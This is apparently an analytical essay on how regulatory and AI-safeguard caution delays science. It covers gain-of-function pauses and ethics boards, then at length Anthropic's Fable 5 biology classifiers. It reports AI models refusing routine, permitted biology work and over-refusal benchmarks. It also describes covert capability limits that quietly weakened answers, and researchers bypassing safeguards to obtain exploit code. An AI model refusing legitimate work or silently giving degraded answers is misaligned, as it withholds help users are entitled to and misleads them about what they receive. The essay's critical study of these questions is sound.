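Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen in ways that can make it more harmful or contagious, usually to learn how it might evolve or how to stop it. In 2011, two teams showed that a few mutations could make bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said the work would help health officials recognise a dangerous strain. Opponents thought the danger from the altered virus outweighed anything scientists could learn from it.

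In October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu, the White House paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause at first affected 21 projects. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) later let ten of them continue, leaving eight on influenza and three on MERS paused. By the NIH's later judgement, the pause had initially covered nearly twice as many projects as it needed to. The government lifted it in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review.

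The second pause began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 5 May 2025. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) put it into effect that June. The agency would end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research in certain foreign countries and suspend funding for it everywhere else until a new policy was ready. It would accept no requests for exceptions. The definition covered research that could have significant consequences for society and that sought or achieved any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen resistant to a useful treatment.

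This disrupted tuberculosis (TB) research. To learn how the bacterium survives antibiotics, scientists often breed or engineer resistant strains and look for the genes responsible. Treatment Action Group (2025), which had urged the FDA in 1994 not to rush saquinavir, counted at least 22 TB projects among the more than 40 that the NIH had suspended by July 2025. The NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

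NIH staff had proposed a shorter list that left out nearly a dozen TB studies they judged safe, but Memoli put those studies back. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces an NIH statement saying that staff had "inappropriately" decided for themselves which projects were dangerous, and that Memoli had ordered a temporary pause for the full list. The NIH said the executive order required this. Still, the agency publicly corrected employees for suspending too few projects and issued no comparable reprimand for suspending too many. Henry Miller described the same asymmetry at the FDA, though the pressure on the NIH came from the White House rather than from fear of a hearing.

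Nobody appears to have published a total value for the suspended grants, and any resulting deaths are even harder to estimate. TB kills more than a million people a year, so even a small contribution to a better drug could matter a great deal, but most of these projects were basic science, years away from any treatment. In the earlier formula for deaths caused by delay, only the length of the delay is known. The scientists and the advocacy group could name the lost projects, which makes this complaint more visible than one about drug loss, but the patients who might have benefited still can't be identified.

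The replacement policy was due in 2025 but arrived in July 2026. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), it bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work on any biological agent. Research that only might fall into that category can still be funded after a review of its risks and benefits. Institutions must check all their life-science projects, and a false certification can make them ineligible for funding for up to five years. The policy doesn't penalize institutions for flagging harmless research, so a cautious administrator has a reason to flag too much.

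Agencies are due to apply the policy from mid-November 2026. Under the 2025 notice, a project suspended that summer could therefore have waited about 16 months, even if the NIH eventually decides it was harmless.

The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy defines the forbidden categories too broadly and will weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist writing for a campaign group, welcomed the ban, particularly on experiments like the bird flu ones and on recreating the 1918 influenza virus. He also approved of the case-by-case review, because no list can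 anticipate every dangerous experiment.

His argument is strongest for those few experiments where an accident could start a pandemic, and much weaker as a reason to suspend routine TB research. Nobody can point to a pandemic that either pause prevented, and scientists still disagree about whether Covid-19 began in a laboratory, so Covid-19 can't settle the matter either.

### Ethics boards

Congress required ethics boards in 1974, after reporters revealed that government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, had watched about 400 Black men with syphilis for decades without treating them. Boards protect people in risky studies, but critics say they also delay research that poses little risk. In a 2011 paper, Simon Whitney, a physician, and Carl Schneider, a law professor, proposed estimating the lives lost to such delays by multiplying the time that ethics review adds to a trial by the number of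 lives per year that the trial's result later saves.

The ISIS-2 trial, published in 1988, found that 8.0% of heart attack patients who received both streptokinase and aspirin died of vascular causes within five weeks, against 13.2% of those who received neither. American hospitals, which used longer consent forms than British ones, recruited patients slowly. If this delayed the result by six months, and the result led doctors to give both drugs to an extra 100,000 patients a year, the drugs would save 5,200 lives a year and the delay would have led to 2,600 deaths. The six months and the 100,000 patients are illustrative, and the estimated number of deaths changes in proportion to each.

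The method has the weaknesses of the beta-blocker counts and some of its own. It works backwards from a trial that succeeded, but many trials find that a treatment does nothing, and delaying those usually causes far fewer deaths. (A trial that reveals a drug is harmful, as the encainide trial did, is an exception.) Other research may also have answered part of the question already. The Italian trial of streptokinase reported in 1986, so a delay to ISIS-2 mattered less than it would have without that evidence. Some of a board's review time also overlaps with contracts and other preparations that would have delayed the trial anyway.

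The calculation also leaves out the participants whom boards protect, and their number is as uncertain as the number of patients harmed by delay. Boards sometimes miss dangers, as in 2001, when Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died in an asthma study that an ethics board at Johns Hopkins University had approved. The next month, federal regulators suspended almost all government-funded research on people at the university for several days. A board that spends six months reviewing a harmless study faces no similar penalty.

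Regulators eventually loosened the rules in response to researchers' complaints. *Exempting low-risk health and medical research from ethics reviews* describes criticism of reviews that add burdens without giving participants any more protection. Since 2019, revised American rules have exempted more low-risk studies, mostly surveys, interviews and research on existing records, and ended yearly re-review for many others. These exemptions would not help a trial like ISIS-2, but another change could. Since 2020, most federally funded studies at several American sites have needed approval from only one board instead of one at every hospital.

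## How much legitimate biology do AI safeguards block?

By late 2026, the safeguards on leading AI models let through most biology questions from students and patients but still blocked much of the work that professional biologists do with viruses, toxins and drug molecules. The evidence comes mostly from the developers or from groups with a stake in the argument, and it consists of counts of blocked requests. Nobody knows how much research those blocks delayed.

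### Anthropic blocks almost everything

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released one new model under two names. Fable 5 was for the public. Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of vetted organisations. Safety classifiers checked every request to Fable. When one flagged a biology question, the system sent it to an older, weaker model from Anthropic's Opus line.

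Anthropic intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, as it wrote two months later in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The launch publicity made the blocking sound minor. Anthropic conceded at the time that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and would sometimes catch harmless requests. It also said that at least 95% of sessions ran without any fallback, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

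Both statements can be true. If 3% of sessions involve biology, a classifier can block every one of them while the other 97% run normally. The 95% figure covers all users, most of whom aren't biologists.

Researchers objected at once. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that some were angriest that the system would in certain cases switch models without telling them. Anthropic soon agreed to show a notice. Without one, a biologist who got a poor answer couldn't have known whether the question was hard or a weaker model had answered it. Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at the company, mocked the policy as "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you."

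A US government order took Fable 5 offline for most of June. When it returned at the start of July, users posted screenshots of school biology questions triggering its safeguards. NDTV Profit (2026) described complaints about questions on how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, mitochondria, and the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. The screenshots are a poor sample because people rarely post ordinary answers. The person who asked about mitochondria also got a basic reply along with the warning. Still, the screenshots are consistent with Anthropic's later account of how much it was blocking.

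### Why so broad?

Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities they couldn't find anywhere else ("uplift"). The company also thought it couldn't easily tell such a user from a scientist. Scientists making a live vaccine, for example, have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom that makes blood pressure crash.

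Anthropic said the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months until it had a more precise classifier. The block left biologists no worse off than that delay would have, because they would have had no access to Fable either way, and everyone else got the model sooner. Compared with a launch under looser rules, the block meant that students and patients lost about six weeks of use before the August update, not counting the time offline. Professional biologists lost more, because the August update did little for them.

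The August post includes a diagram that arranges biology requests along a line, from harmless on the left to harmful on the right, in four bands:

- Clearly benign requests, which the classifier allows.
- A "safety margin" of requests that are very likely benign but that the classifier blocks anyway.
- Dual-use requests, which it blocks.
- Clearly harmful requests, which it blocks.

The classifier blocks everything past a boundary on a scale from harmless to dangerous. At launch the boundary was far toward the harmless end, which made the safety margin very wide. In August Anthropic moved it toward the dangerous end, which narrowed the margin but still left dual-use requests blocked.

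To do this, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules about what to allow, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology fallbacks dropped by about 85%.

A developer can get a drop like that by making the classifier better at telling dangerous requests from legitimate ones, or by letting more of both through. Anthropic says it did the first, and that it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. This is a weaker claim than saying the new classifier catches as many dangerous requests as the old one.

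### What the 85% counts

In August, Anthropic applied the 85% reduction to all "biology-related fallbacks". *Made with Fable 5.1*, its September announcement of the next version, said that the new safeguards fired 85% less often on *benign* requests about elementary biology and medicine. These are different quantities, and the second doesn't show whether researchers are blocked less often. If, of every 100 biology requests the launch classifier blocked, 90 came from students and patients and 10 from researchers, letting through 85 of the 90 would cut the total by 85% without helping any researchers.

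In August, Anthropic said that Fable 5 still fell back to a weaker model on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and so wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic doesn't count these fallbacks as false positives, because it defines a false positive as the classifier firing on content outside its scope, and it deliberately put dual-use biology in scope. By that definition, the classifier is working correctly when a virologist developing a vaccine gets the weaker model, even if the restriction is wrongful.

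This makes it less reassuring that Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* lists biology among the categories with its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. Anthropic charges users for requests that its biology classifier blocks before the model has answered, but not for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same point. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

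The classifier also scans everything the model reads, including uploaded files and search results, so a biologist can trigger it by asking a harmless question about a paper that contains restricted material. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, and the same material may trigger the classifier again.

### What has happened since

Fable 5.1 kept the August rules. Shortly before the release, Anthropic had offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but it acknowledged in *Expanding support for scientists* that researchers in biology and chemistry would still be limited to Opus models.

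Fable 5.2 followed in November. In early testing it blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than 5.1, and Anthropic said the safeguards were just as robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If Anthropic measured both reductions the same way, which it may not have, then for every 100 biology requests blocked at launch, about 15 were blocked in August and 9 in November. The same article still describes Fable's classifiers as blocking "most biology research tasks". By mid-November, life scientists could apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme.

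A drop in blocked requests can also be a bad sign, because biologists stop asking once they learn that Fable won't help them. The count misses the requests they no longer make, just as the FDA's records miss drugs that companies decide not to submit.

Outsiders have also had little chance to check the risks that the safeguards are meant to reduce. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, complained that Anthropic had disclosed no third-party assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risks, although the company had given outside groups an early version to assess for other dangers.

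### What a fallback costs

A fallback still gives the user an answer, so the loss is the difference between two models. One rough guide is Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks that a model carries out on a computer. These are Anthropic's own scores, the last of them from Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 (the fallback for biology) | 29.0% |
| Fable 5 | 24.7% |
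| Fable 5.1 | 52.6% |
| Fable 5.2 | 74.6% |

The standard error on the first three scores is about four points, so the test could not detect any loss to blocked users in August. By November, Fable 5.2 solved more than twice as many tasks as the model that answered biology requests in its place. There were fewer restrictions by then, but each wrongful one did more harm.

However, the benchmark is a crude measure of how much biology the safeguards block. Mythos 5.2, the version with looser safeguards, scored 75.3%, less than a point above Fable 5.2. Few of the tasks probably trigger the biology classifier.

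Protein design gives a better idea of what the public version withholds. Many drugs work by attaching, or binding, to a target in the body, so researchers start by looking for a molecule that binds well. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins for 12 targets, and two outside organisations tested them in the laboratory. Nearly half of the designs bound to their targets, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. One target was a protein from Nipah virus, which is often fatal in people, so the experiment could be a first step towards a treatment but also falls squarely within the dual-use band.

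The safeguards may matter more here than the difference in strength between the models. On a later version of the test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6%, but Anthropic ran Opus with its safeguards off, and a scientist with an ordinary subscription doesn't get that version.

### OpenAI and the others

OpenAI's 2025 account of its biology safeguards, which promised to "err on the side of caution", sets out principles but gives no refusal rates. OpenAI said it wouldn't wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. It considered help with failed laboratory work risky in the wrong hands, and it planned strict safeguards for any model that could meaningfully help a novice with basic training create a biological threat.

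OpenAI planned to have the same model answer dual-use questions but leave out the working detail, while Anthropic's classifier sends the whole question to another model. The companies' published statements don't show which approach obstructs biologists more often, but two independent benchmarks have compared models from several developers.

### BioTIER

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing biological catastrophes, built a benchmark called BioTIER to catch models that refuse too little as well as those that refuse too much. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes 542 questions that 15 specialists with doctorate-level expertise wrote by hand and checked over three rounds. The questions fall into three sets:

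| Set | Questions | What a model should do |
|---|---|---|
| The most dangerous knowledge | 249 | Refuse everyone |
| Dual-use research | 149 | Refuse the public, answer verified researchers |
| Harmless biology, including questions close to the line | 144 | Answer everyone |

SecureBio put the questions to 52 models from ten developers. On the two sets that models should refuse, scores ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. On the harmless set, nearly every model answered nearly every question. Many scored 100%, and the most cautious scored 75%, refusing about 36 questions. Most of the harmless questions that models refused were close to a dangerous topic.

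The models that refused the most dangerous questions also tended to refuse more harmless ones. But in the three months while SecureBio was finishing the work, Google changed the safeguards on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the model's refusals of dangerous questions rose by almost 30% while its refusals of harmless ones did not change. Over the same period, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 began refusing fewer dangerous questions, while Anthropic's Opus 4.8 barely changed. An old refusal rate may therefore describe a safeguard that the developer has since replaced.

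BioTIER doesn't show that safeguards leave legitimate research alone. Its scoring treats refusal as the correct response to a member of the public on all 149 dual-use questions in its middle set, so a model loses no marks for refusing every one. But most people who ask such questions are presumably scientists and students. SecureBio says they should get access by verifying themselves. Until that verification exists and works, refusing them still counts as a success on the benchmark.

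### BioSecBench-Refusal

In *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, LatchBio, which makes data-analysis software for biologists, tested AI agents on research tasks instead of questions. Fourteen experts adapted 61 routine tasks from published studies. Another 46 "red-team" tasks were fictional projects that looked like real research but concealed a biological hazard. LatchBio ran the tasks on 16 pairings of a model with the software that lets it act as an agent.

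The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks, and between 1% and 62% of the concealed hazards. Nearly all of them refused routine work more often than hazardous work. Opus models refused the most tasks of both kinds. The gap grew as the laboratory containment level a task would need rose from 1 to 3, the level tuberculosis research normally needs, so scientists studying serious diseases were affected most.

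Part of this result comes from how LatchBio built the test. The harmless routine tasks were full of phrases such as "immune evasion", while the experts wrote the dangerous red-team tasks to avoid obvious phrases, so a filter that reacts to wording is bound to do badly. The same filter might do much better on ordinary traffic, where some people with bad intentions will ask bluntly. Disguised requests are still the main concern, because a competent attacker would disguise theirs.

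Refusal rates on the two kinds of task also rose and fell together across models, with a correlation of 0.91. The more cautious setups refused more of both and showed little ability to tell them apart.

Most refusals came from the company's filter, not the model. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks before the model could act, and the model itself refused another 4%. LatchBio suggests that letting a model reason about a task might help, and in one version of the test it asked the agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of doing it. In that version GPT-5.5 and Grok caught 14.5–19.6% of the hazards, up from 13%, an improvement of three tasks at best. But one GPT-5.5 setup refused 60% of the routine tasks, because the model's own refusals rose from 4% to 20%. On these numbers, reasoning mostly made the model more likely to refuse. LatchBio calls the estimates preliminary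 because the filter left the models few decisions to make.

LatchBio has customers who want fewer refusals, and one of its partners on the project had complained of daily "frustration" with AI in bioengineering. SecureBio's purpose is to prevent catastrophes. Each organisation chose which requests counted as legitimate, and those choices account for much of the difference between worst cases of 25% and 74%. The results don't really conflict, because a model can answer almost every harmless question a student might ask and still refuse to analyse a virologist's data.

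### One question, nine runs

Sequencing all the DNA in a patient's sample can identify an infection, but human DNA usually swamps the microbe's. Laboratories can remove much of it with saponin, a soap-like plant compound that bursts human cells so that an enzyme can digest their DNA. In September 2026 Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), asked six models to research how this works and why it works best in very salty liquid. Four were "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. Quick, a molecular biologist who wrote the question, graded the answers:

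| Model | Grade at high effort | Grade at maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (open) | 75% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 60% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 70% | 75% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (open) | 70% | not available |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75% | not run |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | refused | not run |

Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. It is hard to see the danger in the question, which concerns cleaning up samples for diagnosis.

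This tiny test used one question, one run at each setting, and a single grader who may well have known which model wrote which answer. DeepSeek's grade moved by 25 points between two effort settings, so the ranking means little. A single run also does not show that Opus 5.5 would always refuse. Constantinides says that in the same week an Opus model refused to define a *k*-mer (a short stretch of DNA of a fixed length) but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. He was annoyed with Anthropic's filters before the test, and wrote it up partly as a complaint.

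It does show how quickly and cheaply a user can get around a block. DeepSeek's better answer took three and a half minutes and cost five cents. A Fable user would probably have got an answer too, because Fable hands biology questions to Opus 5, which answered this one well. On questions that freely available models can handle, a block delays a scientist by a few minutes and an attacker by about the same. SecureBio estimates that open models are only about four months behind closed ones, and found that even the most cautious open model refused fewer than half of the dangerous questions.

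### The hantavirus report

AI safeguards reportedly blocked CDC researchers during a hantavirus outbreak in 2026. If so, this case would be much more serious. A search of news coverage and the wider web found no first-hand account, so the report remains unverified, though it could still be true.

The hantavirus outbreak began on a cruise ship in April, and doctors identified the virus on 2 May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The CDC is not even a player* (2026). Fable 5 was not publicly available until more than five weeks later, so its classifier can't have blocked anyone at the start. An earlier Claude model could have, since Constantinides calls the filters on Opus before Fable "comically strict".

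Even if someone confirmed the report, it would be hard to show that the block had hurt a patient. The experts in the Los Angeles Times were complaining about an agency that had lost scientists to layoffs and was slow to respond for its own reasons. No American passengers fell ill, according to *Quick takes*, a news brief from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre.

### From blocked requests to delayed findings

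Estimating the harm from the blocks requires knowing how many researchers they affected, how much time each one lost, and how often that time would have led to an earlier discovery. The published figures relate only to the first, and most are percentages of a total the companies haven't given.

The second number could vary enormously even if the count of blocked requests stays the same. Suppose safeguards block 10,000 researchers once each. If each researcher switches to another model and loses four minutes, the total loss is about 17 working weeks. If each has to do a week's analysis by hand, the total is 10,000 weeks, or roughly 200 working years.

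The link between lost time and lost discoveries is even weaker. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that speeding up drug development depends in many respects more on "policy and operational bottlenecks" than on better science. A month saved at the design stage brings a drug forward by a month only if nothing later holds it up, and most drugs fail in human trials anyway. For a vaccine in the middle of an epidemic, however, saving a month can matter a great deal, as the Covid-19 estimates showed.

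A new drug usually takes at least ten years to reach patients, and Fable 5 came out only in June 2026. If its safeguards have already delayed a useful drug, nobody could see the effect yet.

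## Do AI developers face the same pressures as the FDA?

AI developers face only some of the same pressures. Critics say the FDA is cautious because patients who die waiting for a drug go unseen, patients injured by a bad drug make the news, and officials get no reward for approving a good one. The first two reasons apply to AI developers in some cases. The third mostly does not, because a developer earns money from the answers it allows, though it can also lose money over them. In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw its best public model for 18 days over a weakness, though nobody has shown that it hurt anyone.

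### Who notices a wrongful restriction?

A biologist who gets a refusal from an AI model knows she has been blocked, and she can complain online or try another company's model a minute later. Her position is closer to that of a drug company, which always knows when its application is stuck, than to that of the patients who are the FDA's invisible victims. If her blocked experiment would have led to a treatment a year sooner, the patients who die in that year will never know about the delay.

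A biologist can complain about Anthropic more freely than a drug company can complain about the FDA, because biologists don't depend on Anthropic's goodwill, at least until they apply for its verification programme. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest blog post, an anonymous biologist complained that Fable 5's launch rules blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework.

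The biologist also doubted the evidence behind the rules. Anthropic doesn't publish the contents of its tests for biological danger, so the biologist looked at a biology benchmark the company had released. One question asked which human organ a dataset came from, although the genes were from mice. The biologist spent about an hour on this, used an AI model for some of the checking, and said that some of the criticisms might be mistaken. Errors in a public benchmark don't show that the private tests are bad, but outsiders have little else to judge by, whereas the FDA's advisers see the trial data before they vote.

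How much anyone can see depends on the method of restriction:

| Method | What a blocked scientist sees | What the developer can count |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | A refusal | Refusals, if it keeps the conversations |
| Classifier with a notice | A message, and often a weaker model's answer | Every flag, but not which flags were mistakes |
| Hidden limits | An answer that is worse than it could have been | Every time the limit applied |
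| Data filtering or unlearning | A vague or wrong answer | Nothing, because no request triggers it |
| Trusted access | A rejected application | Rejections, but not the scientists who never applied |

Data filtering comes closest to drug loss. Measuring what it removed requires training a second model on the unfiltered text and comparing the two. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues did this with fairly small models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) and found that filtering out dual-use biology caused no noticeable loss of general ability. But general tests are unlikely to detect the loss of knowledge a virologist would need, and a company has little commercial reason to pay to train its largest model twice.

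### The hidden limits on Fable 5

Developers can also hide a restriction on purpose. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it disclosed in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, a report on test results and safeguards, that the model would quietly give weaker help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that users would get no notice and that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Users did see a notice when the system switched models for biology and cybersecurity requests.

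One argument for hiding a limit is security. Someone who sees a block knows to rephrase the question or go elsewhere, while someone who gets a mediocre answer may not. Anthropic said that its approach avoided "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". But a hidden limit also fools honest users. A researcher who trusts a deliberately weak answer may drop a good idea, which could waste more time than a refusal would.

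Critics objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its own best model for AI research while weakening it for everyone else. Unlike an FDA official, who has nothing to gain from holding back a drug, a developer might benefit from holding back a rival.

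By the next day, Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the limits visible. It did not say it would lift them, and it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

As the critics' theory predicts, people complained once they knew about the restriction, and Anthropic responded. They knew about it only because Anthropic had disclosed it. The model had been out for a few hours, and nobody had worked out the restriction from its answers. The people affected were AI researchers with large audiences, who were as well placed to protest as the AIDS activists had been. Biologists, whom the launch rules blocked much more often, waited two months for a partial fix. That difference is partly technical, because adding a notice is easier than retraining a classifier.

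### Does anyone notice a wrongful permission?

Dangerous answers are less visible than bad drugs. Doctors and patients report injuries to the FDA, but usually only the developer can see what its model told someone. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic believed it was the first company to publish such evidence.

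| Project | What the safeguards did | Harmless purpose | Feared use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Blocked the requests | Vaccines and treatments | A more contagious virus |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Confined the user to two weak models | Early warning of a pandemic strain | Creating one |
| How the smallpox family of viruses evades immunity | Let Opus 5 draft a grant application in about an hour | A weakened virus | A strengthened one |
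| A catalogue of venom molecules | Mostly let the work through | Painkillers | Paralysing agents |
| Redesigning toxins | Mostly let the work through | Medicines | New toxins |

Anthropic did not assert that any of these scientists meant harm. It banned accounts in all five cases, but in the last two it cited its ban on use from countries it doesn't serve. The scientists' intent remained uncertain even though the company could examine the conversations, which ran to thousands of messages in the bird flu case. Sometimes scientists may not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic pointed to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

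Drug regulators have an easier problem than AI developers, because a large enough trial will usually show whether a drug works, but no trial will show what the venom researcher intended. One of the better arguments for FDA caution is that waiting a year brings useful information, and that argument is weaker for AI. A developer that withholds an answer for a year may learn more about what the model can do, or build a better way to check who is asking, but it learns almost nothing about that particular user.

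The classifier did not block the venom and toxin work because it was designed to stop novices from making known weapons capable of mass casualties, and these projects involved new compounds that don't spread from person to person. Anthropic concluded that a classifier alone can't allow the benefits of such work while preventing the harm, so the most capable biology tools should go only to vetted users.

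The investigation also revealed some likely wrongful restrictions. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Its country rules bar those scientists regardless of their research, and they would struggle to complain publicly about losing access they were not supposed to have.

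Some news reports were less careful about intent. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic had not claimed. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* made clear that the company wasn't alleging intent to harm. The National (2026) quoted a sceptic on X who complained that nobody could verify Anthropic's claims. The complaint is fair, because the company withheld the names of the institutions and countries and some of the biological details. Anthropic is also the only source for its own failures, so the public learns about wrongful permissions only when the company looks for them and decides to publish.

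### Could investigators trace an attack to a model?

To blame a developer for a biological attack, someone would have to recognise the outbreak as deliberate, find the attacker, recover the attacker's conversations with the model, and show that the model's answers made a difference. If each step had a 50% chance of success, a developer would be blamed for one attack in 16.

A deliberate outbreak can be hard to recognize. Anthropic noted that a deliberate release of chikungunya would be difficult to tell from a natural outbreak, because the virus already circulates. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh put salmonella in salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon, and 751 people fell ill. Health officials at first suspected that restaurant workers had spread it by accident. The attack came to light about a year later, after Rajneesh accused some of his own followers.

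Once police have a suspect, finding that person's conversations with an AI model can be easy. In January 2025, a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas and died. Within a week, police announced that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI replied that the answers contained only information already available on the internet, so the dispute was over whether they had made a difference. A biological attack might take much longer to plan, and the relevant conversations could be gone by the time it happened. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep Fable data for 30 days, but some customers of its other models have contracts under which it keeps nothing.

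The odds of one in 16 are probably too low for a large attack. Thousands of deaths would bring a huge investigation, and newspapers and politicians wouldn't wait for proof that the model had mattered. Still, the harm is easier to overlook than a baby's injuries from thalidomide, and more like the deaths from encainide, which doctors wrongly attributed to heart disease.

### Blame without a victim

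Developers also risk punishment for what their models might do. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter didn't specify the security concern.

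The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and prompted it to identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and that all could produce the same demonstration. If so, the weakness gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, although it said government testers agreed that its safeguards were very strong.

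The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This resembles what critics say happens at the FDA. Officials saw a possible wrongful permission, and the company responded by accepting more wrongful restrictions, whose harm nobody has estimated.

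The defences that Anthropic chose also show which error it expected the government to care about. In its statement on the day of the order, it cited users' complaints that the safeguards were "overly broad" as evidence of how strong they were. It later proposed that the industry score each method of evading safeguards on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond other available tools;
- how many harmful tasks it unlocks;
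- how easily someone can turn it into an attack;
- how easily others can find it.

The Amazon technique would have scored low on the first criterion, so the scheme could discourage overreaction. But the scheme scores only failures to block. Anthropic also set up a round-the-clock team to watch for reports of such failures, and announced no comparable team for harmless requests that its classifiers had blocked.

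### Is this a worse FDA?

The FDA decides before a drug goes on sale, while the June order came after release and worked more like a recall. The White House had also begun to vet new models through an officially voluntary evaluation process, set up by an executive order of 2 June. The Cato Institute argued that the Fable episode had turned this process into a de facto licensing system, and noted that OpenAI had delayed its ChatGPT-5.6 model, reportedly at the White House's request.

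Cato, a critic of the FDA, thought this arrangement might be worse. The FDA has a legal mandate and known standards, must give reasons, and allows appeals. Anthropic had only verbal evidence of the problem and had to negotiate in private. A company in that position can't find out how much testing is enough, so it may add restrictions that nobody requested. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality.

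Cato's criticism of the process is persuasive, but it offers no evidence of how much harm the suspension did. The suspension lasted 18 days, and customers could still use every other Claude model and other companies' models. An FDA review lasts much longer, and the drug under review usually has no equivalent. An arbitrary process can do less harm than an orderly one if it is much shorter. It could do more if companies start holding back models to avoid a dispute, which would be hard to observe from outside.

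Anthropic itself wants stronger regulation. A framework it published in June (Anthropic 2026) would require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in outside evaluators and report incidents. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposed giving the government power to block models that fail safety tests, as the Federal Aviation Administration can with aircraft. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three.

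In the same essay, Amodei worried that the FDA would slow down drugs designed with AI. He expects AI to produce more drug candidates, with larger benefits and fewer side effects, and thinks that agencies used to seeing drugs fail will be too sceptical of them. He therefore wants drug regulation to be more flexible, while also supporting stronger regulation of AI.

The two positions are consistent if the worst outcome of a bad AI model is far worse than that of a bad drug. But an agency that blocks a model also delays the drugs that scientists would have designed with it. Amodei accepts that regulation can reduce a product's benefits, and he wants safeguards against arbitrary decisions, but none of his listed proposals would require the regulator to estimate the benefits lost by blocking a model. His proposals could therefore reproduce the incentive he dislikes at the FDA.

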